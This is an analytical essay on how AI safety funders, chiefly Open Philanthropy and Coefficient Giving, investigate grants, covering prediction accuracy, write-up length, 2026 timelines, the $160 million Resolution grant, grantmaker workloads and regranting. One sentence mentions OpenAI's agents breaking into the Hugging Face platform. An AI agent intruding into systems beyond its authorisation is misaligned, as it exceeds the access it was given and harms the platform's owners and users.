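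Karnofsky then divided the merged list into tiers. About 40% of the money had gone to grants in tier 4 or better, which Open Philanthropy would still fund. Another 30% or so had gone to tier 5, which it would fund only under certain conditions, including that the grant did not take much time to investigate. His best guess was that 55% of the past grantmaking would pass the new bar. He did not regard the other 45% as bad grants, because the bar had risen when money became scarcer.

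The exercise is a poor test of the original investigations. The people ranking the grants had often made them, and most of the results were not yet known. The percentages also depend heavily on how a few large grants were ranked. Haydn Belfield, replying to Karnofsky, counted 142 grants in the period worth about $235 million. A single grant of $38.9 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology was a sixth of that total. Switching that grant between passing and failing would change the share that passed by about 17 percentage points.

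Open Philanthropy published neither the grants' ranks nor the hours spent on each one, so readers cannot compare the two to learn whether investigation helped. Even that comparison could mislead, since staff look longest at the proposals they find most doubtful. The tier-5 rule makes the comparison less reliable still for later grants. If marginal grants go ahead only when they need little investigation, lightly investigated grants will do worse on average, even if more study would not have improved any decision.

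Several readers asked Open Philanthropy to publish the tiers, partly so that founders of new projects could see what it wanted. Some heads of organizations offered to let it publish their own tier, even if it was low. Others expected people to read the tiers as verdicts on whole organizations, although the staff had ranked only particular grants.

### Scoring the staff's predictions

The evidence is better on whether grant investigators can predict what their grantees will do. Many investigators include predictions in their internal write-ups, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will reach a milestone within a year. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) found 2,850 such predictions, 743 of which staff had scored as true or false. Write-ups had three to eight predictions on average, and those for larger grants tended to have more.

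Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always predicts 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217.

Most of the staff's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 30% chance, for example, happened about 30% of the time. Predictions made with more than 90% confidence came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of those. The forecasts were useful but weaker on resolution, which measures how well they separated what happened from what didn't. Their resolution was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, the same as sorting events into two equal groups and having 69% of one and 31% of the other happen.

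Investigators typically scored their own predictions, and the 743 they scored were not a random sample. Nearly 500 others were overdue for scoring, many of them awaiting a renewal. Investigators also made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, so the results are weak evidence of how well they could predict if they spent longer. Prieto did not compare grants investigated at length with grants investigated briefly. A grantee can also do what the investigator predicted on a project that was not worth funding.

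A practical way to test whether extra study helps would be to have investigators make the same predictions before and after an investigation, and check how much the second set improved. A more direct experiment would give a random half of similar proposals extra study and compare how the two halves did, but with hits-based giving it would have little chance of detecting a benefit. If extra study raised the share of great successes from 10% to 12%, a worthwhile gain, detecting it by the usual statistical standards would take about 3,800 grants in each half. Open Philanthropy had recommended a little over 3,500 grants in total by about 2024.

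Comparing whole foundations is no easier. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Hurford offered $1,500, later $2,000, to anyone who would compare the track records of big foundations that took risks with those of more cautious funders. He gave up in August 2017 because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the rest typically had none from before 2000.

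### One-paragraph explanations of large grants

Open Philanthropy stopped publishing detailed accounts of most grants in 2016, and outsiders have since had little information with which to judge its investigations. Grilo (2024), in *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants...*, looked at the largest grant in each of Open Philanthropy's 30 focus areas. These grants averaged $14.2 million, and for 23 of them the main text of the public write-up was a single paragraph.

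Open Philanthropy's *Why we don't write in detail about every grant* had long argued that writing takes scarce staff time and that some grantees are uncomfortable with what the staff would want to say. MathiasKB, a forum user replying to Grilo, added that readers would find mistakes in anything the funder published and treat them as proof of incompetence, even though avoiding them would not have been worth the staff's time. He had seen some of the internal analyses and thought they were "pretty good". Other readers answered that GiveWell publishes its analyses, gets criticized for them, and is more trusted as a result.

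I think staff time is a weak argument against longer write-ups for the 30 grants Grilo picked, which were worth about $426 million. If each write-up took 20 hours, which is my assumption, all 30 would take 600 hours, less than a third of one employee's year. Staff time is a better argument for the hundreds of small grants. A grantee's discomfort can be a good reason at any grant size, especially if applicants would tell staff less once they knew that what they said might appear online.

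None of this shows that Open Philanthropy investigated these grants lightly. MathiasKB's remark and the predictions Prieto collected are evidence of internal work that the public never saw, but they don't show how deep it went. Another commenter, Jason, suggested a low-effort way to find out, which was to publish a fuller account of about 10% of grants, chosen at random after the decisions. He had mainly funders of many modest grants in mind, but the suggestion would suit Open Philanthropy too. For the 142 grants Belfield counted, it would have meant about 14 write-ups in 18 months. Investigators could not have saved their best work for the published grants, because they would not have known in advance which ones those would be.

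## Larger AI safety grants and new criticism of the process, 2025 to December 2026

Coefficient Giving planned to give over $1 billion to AI safety work in 2026, more than twice its 2025 total, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. 80,000 Hours is a careers advice group, and Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers told the group that a staff shortage still limited how much they could give. Unless the funder hired as fast as its budget grew, its staff would have less time to investigate each dollar granted.

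### The process in 2026

A grant now goes through five stages. The first three are strong interest, investigation and conditional approval, and staff judge the grant during these much as they did before. In the fourth, formal approval, a separate body such as Good Ventures or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation carries out legal checks and pays the grant. In the fifth, the investigator follows the grantee's progress and considers whether to renew the grant.

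Coefficient Giving still expects a typical investigation to take one to three months, as it did around 2024, but it now expects applicants to spend about 20 hours on the process, up from two to ten. Complex and multi-year grants usually take four to six months. The funder no longer tells applicants that a small, urgent or familiar project may take a week or less. It gives no reason for these changes. Larger grants might explain the extra hours, or the old estimate may have been too low. The burden is greatest, relative to the size of the grant, for people who ask for little. If an applicant's hour is worth $100, 20 hours are worth 4% of a $50,000 grant and 0.04% of a $5 million one.

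Grant size still affects Coefficient Giving's process in three ways. Some programs use the strong interest stage only for especially large or complex grants. A renewal can skip that stage if it is not significantly larger than the previous grant. Small grants may not get the usual six-monthly check-ins after payment. Coefficient Giving publishes no dollar threshold for any of the three.

Whether a grantee must write reports depends on its legal form rather than the size of its grant. The funder does not ask for reports by default, but the law sometimes requires them from individuals, companies and foreign groups without American tax-exempt status. A researcher with a $10,000 grant may therefore have to write a report when an American charity with a $10 million grant does not.

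The published figures are enough to work out two timelines, counting a month as 30 days and using the median payment times for 2024.

| Stage | Individual with a simple project | US nonprofit with a complex multi-year request |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 30 to 90 days | 120 to 180 days |
| Decision by senior staff | 7 to 14 days | 7 to 14 days |
| Payment | 22 days | 22 days |
| Total | 59 to 126 days | 149 to 216 days |

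These totals leave out the first conversation and the strong interest write-up, which have no published times. Coefficient Giving describes the start of the payment period inconsistently, once as conditional approval and once as formal approval. If it starts at conditional approval, the 22 days include the decision and both totals fall by one to two weeks. The nonprofit may wait longer than the median if its grant involves several payments or unusual legal work.

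The difference between the two applicants comes entirely from the investigation. The funder breaks down payment times by type of recipient but not by amount. The median was 22 days for individuals and American nonprofits, 40 for foreign nonprofits, 50 for American universities and 76 for foreign ones. A professor at a foreign university with a simple project would wait 113 to 180 days in total, and could wait longer than an American nonprofit seeking a complex grant worth a hundred times as much.

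### Screening the 2025 applications

Open calls attract many more ideas than staff can investigate. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy asked for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million, so the budget could pay for eight grants at the top of the range or 800 at the bottom.

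Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, which staff aimed to answer within two weeks. If staff liked the idea, they asked for research plans, a timeline, a budget and details of the organization, and tried to decide within about two months of receiving them. They would probably need only these documents and a short video call for a small grant, but for a larger one they wanted to discuss their biggest concerns with the applicant. New research organizations faced extra due diligence and a higher bar. Some requests for computing and other research expenses could go faster.

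80,000 Hours tells prospective grantmakers that a single call might bring in 500 projects. Suppose that a staff member reads each expression of interest in 15 minutes, that one in five gets through, and that a full investigation takes 40 hours. Screening would then take 125 hours and investigation 4,000, compared with 20,000 hours to investigate everyone. If the short form takes an applicant an hour and an investigation takes them 20, applicants would spend a total of 2,500 hours instead of 10,000. But staff would reject 80% of applicants at the screening stage, which takes only 3% of the staff's total time.

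Staff will reject some good projects after reading 300 words. Open Philanthropy reduced this risk by inviting some applicants to revise and resubmit, and by letting people send several ideas. It also listed 21 research areas, starred its favorites, and acknowledged that the list leaned toward areas its evaluators already knew. Staff can judge a short pitch more reliably in a field they know, but they may reject an unfamiliar idea because none of them understands it. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for some topics, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, although hits-based giving would seem to favor taking chances on such work.

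### A $160 million grant in six weeks

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit set up in June to research AI alignment. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The sum is more than five times the 2017 grant to OpenAI.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. That is ordinary for a simple grant and much shorter than the four to six months Coefficient Giving says complex ones take. The first conversation must have happened by late May, before the nonprofit was a month old and probably before it existed. Coefficient Giving's staff must have had almost no organizational record to study, so they were judging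 the people and the plan.

Six weeks could still be long enough for a deep investigation. Under the simple model of diminishing returns, which uses invented numbers, a grant this large would warrant about 550 hours of work, which two or three people working full time could do in six weeks. But Resolution gives no staff hours in its announcement and names no outside reviewers, so the speed is better evidence that the grant was a priority than that it was investigated deeply.

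Coefficient Giving committed $108 million of the grant outright and made the other $52 million conditional on a combination of hiring success and compute needs. When staff award a grant like this, they have to guess how many excellent researchers a new nonprofit can recruit while AI companies compete for the same people, but a year later they can count them. If, for example, there were a 40% chance that hiring would go badly, and the extra $52 million would then do no good, paying it at the start would waste about $21 million on average. More interviews might improve the guess a little, but a condition lets the funder see how hiring goes before paying the rest.

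Conditions like these move part of the checking to after the award, which makes it harder for the grantee to plan. They add no later check on the $108 million, about two-thirds of the total, which depends on what the staff concluded in those six weeks. The announced conditions also do not mention research results, and a group can hire quickly and spend its computing budget without producing good research. The $108 million includes a small budget for Resolution to make its own grants, so Resolution's staff will have to do some investigating too.

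A grantee with a longer history needs less investigation. Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Coefficient Giving had supported Redwood for years and could look at what the group had done with earlier grants.

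### How grantmakers spend their hours

Julian Hazell worked on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team for two and a half years, then left for the Astralis Foundation, a smaller funder. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. He said he had low confidence in this estimate and had spent 20 minutes on it. If these people direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million.

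Grantmakers can't spend all their time on investigations. Hazell guessed that he spent a third of his time on other work, such as advising grantees, hiring, and writing strategy memos. He spent part of the rest on "active" grantmaking, which means thinking of a project the field needs and finding someone to run it. Coefficient Giving paused its open call for AI governance partly to free staff for this. An employee explained in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that active grantmaking needs far more staff time per dollar than other kinds. An investigator who helped design a project starts out knowing a lot about it, but may also find it harder to turn down.

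Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. A grantmaker who moves $100 million and has about 1,330 hours left after other work could spend 133 hours on each of ten $10 million grants, or 13 hours on each of a hundred $1 million grants, before counting time spent on rejected proposals. The simple model calls for about 120 hours for a $10 million grant and 25 for a $1 million grant, so at this pace a grantmaker has time for proper investigations only if the grants are large.

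Hazell argued for hiring more people because he had regularly seen plausibly good proposals rejected, or left in the queue too long, for lack of time to evaluate them. He also pointed to successes such as MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. It received its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project with no permanent full-time staff, and now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people. He said many of the best examples were too sensitive to publish.

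The neglected proposals are better evidence than the successes, since one famous grant is weak evidence of what the next grantmaker would find. Hazell was describing his own profession, and the proposals are not public. But Open Philanthropy had admitted the same problem in 2023, and Favaloro had largely conceded it.

### The case for written scores

In June 2025, the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, argued that more grantmakers would not help much if their methods were poor. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund had all turned his group down, and it had stopped operating for lack of money. He used LinkedIn and staff biographies to check the backgrounds of the AI safety grantmakers at those four funders and at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A few had worked at ordinary nonprofits, but he found nobody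 who had made grants at a conventional foundation.

He thought they lacked a basic tool, the written scoring sheet. He had spent five years helping to run competitions for homelessness funding, in which a program could earn, for example, up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. In its rejection letter, Open Philanthropy praised his group's policy ideas but doubted its political skill and lobbying record, without giving scores or benchmarks. The funder had published criteria for AI governance grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness, but said that it weighed them "holistically". He wanted staff to score every criterion and explain in writing whenever they overruled the total. He estimated that half a percent of Open Philanthropy's AI governance budget, or about $600,000 a year, would pay for people to design and explain such a system.

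His description of the method is broadly right. 80,000 Hours reports that AI safety grantmakers mostly use personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants, and make fewer cost-effectiveness calculations than grantmakers in some other fields. They do check applicants' claims with former colleagues and neutral experts. One grantmaker said he looks for whatever would make him say no the fastest, so that he can concentrate on the strongest proposals. There may therefore be a good reason why a rejected applicant's investigation was short, but an applicant who receives a vague letter cannot tell whether there was.

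His argument about feedback is stronger evidence than his count of staff, which does not show that experience at a conventional foundation leads to better AI safety grants. Malaria funders can see whether cases fall, but nobody can observe whether a policy paper made an AI catastrophe less likely, so AI safety grantmakers may work for years without learning which of their methods succeed.

That argument also counts against scoring sheets. An apartment is worth roughly what it seems to be worth, but nobody knows how many meetings with congressional staff equal one good research paper. Points would make guesses look precise, and one grantmaker warned him that groups would schedule useless meetings to earn them. But scores would show whether staff applied the same standards to two applicants, and the funder could later compare the scores with what grantees achieved. Scoring may not be worth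 the trouble for a $50,000 grant, but for a $10 million grant it would add perhaps a few hours to an investigation that already takes a hundred or more.

### Faster money and the memory of 2022

Other people want funders to be quicker. Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors share evaluators and split the cost of grants, complains that the average charitable application takes more than six months. It cites no data, and some AI safety funders promise much faster decisions. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered a final decision within eight weeks for a 2026 call in which most grants were between $100,000 and $2 million. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, applying on its platform takes a few minutes and only four sections are compulsory.

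The short form shifts the work to the evaluators, who debate each other's recommendations. Donors can read almost all of the evaluations before they commit money, which is far more than the public can read about a typical Coefficient Giving grant. The evaluators' pay is a possible weakness. They get 2% of the money that donors allocate to them, so an evaluator entrusted with $5 million earns $100,000 whether they fund five projects or a hundred. Lightcone Commons believes that many of the most effective grants are small, but it pays evaluators no more for the extra work of finding them.

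The worry about fast grantmaking dates from 2022, when the FTX Future Fund gave selected people, called regrantors, budgets to recommend grants from. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, wrote on November 23 that a period of "freewheeling regranting" might be returning. He had heard of groups of friends performing for regrantors, and at least one story of a regrantor favoring people they found attractive. These reports are secondhand, but investigating the applicant's project would not reveal the problem they describe, because it concerns the investigator's conduct. Young wanted stronger reporting of conflicts of interest and suggested prediction markets on whether Lightcone's evaluators would fail to declare an important one.

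Austin Chen of Manifund, which runs a regranting program, replied that the major errors of 2022 were failures to make good grants. He wasn't sure the FTX program had been right to keep its regrantors' names private, and Manifund makes its regrantors' names public. He also proposed an "AI safety court" that would hear allegations about people in the field and publish its reasoning. If it worked, funders could consult one public finding instead of each making its own inquiries about the same applicant.

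Young also thought that donors had been investigated too little, and that this had been very harmful. In his view, Open Philanthropy should have paid for investigations of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and of its own donors, Moskovitz and Tuna. Matching effort to grant size does not reduce the risk that comes from donors. When FTX collapsed, small and large grantees both lost their funding, however carefully anyone had studied their projects.

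Donors' fortunes could fall again. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value within two years, and suspected that major AI safety donors were heavily exposed. One person he consulted reported an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, and would have guessed higher. The 10% estimate gives donors only a small reason to spend quickly. It implies about a 2.6% chance of a crash during six extra months of investigation, so even if all the money were in AI shares, the expected loss would be about 2% of the grant. Another commenter thought money for AI safety might be worth much less after a crash anyway.

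The risk of losing the people who would run a project is a better reason to hurry. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and wanted to start an organization. Both had other job offers, and she thought the grant would probably not have happened if the funder had moved more slowly. An established group with a year's funding in the bank can wait for a longer investigation, even if it asks for the same amount.
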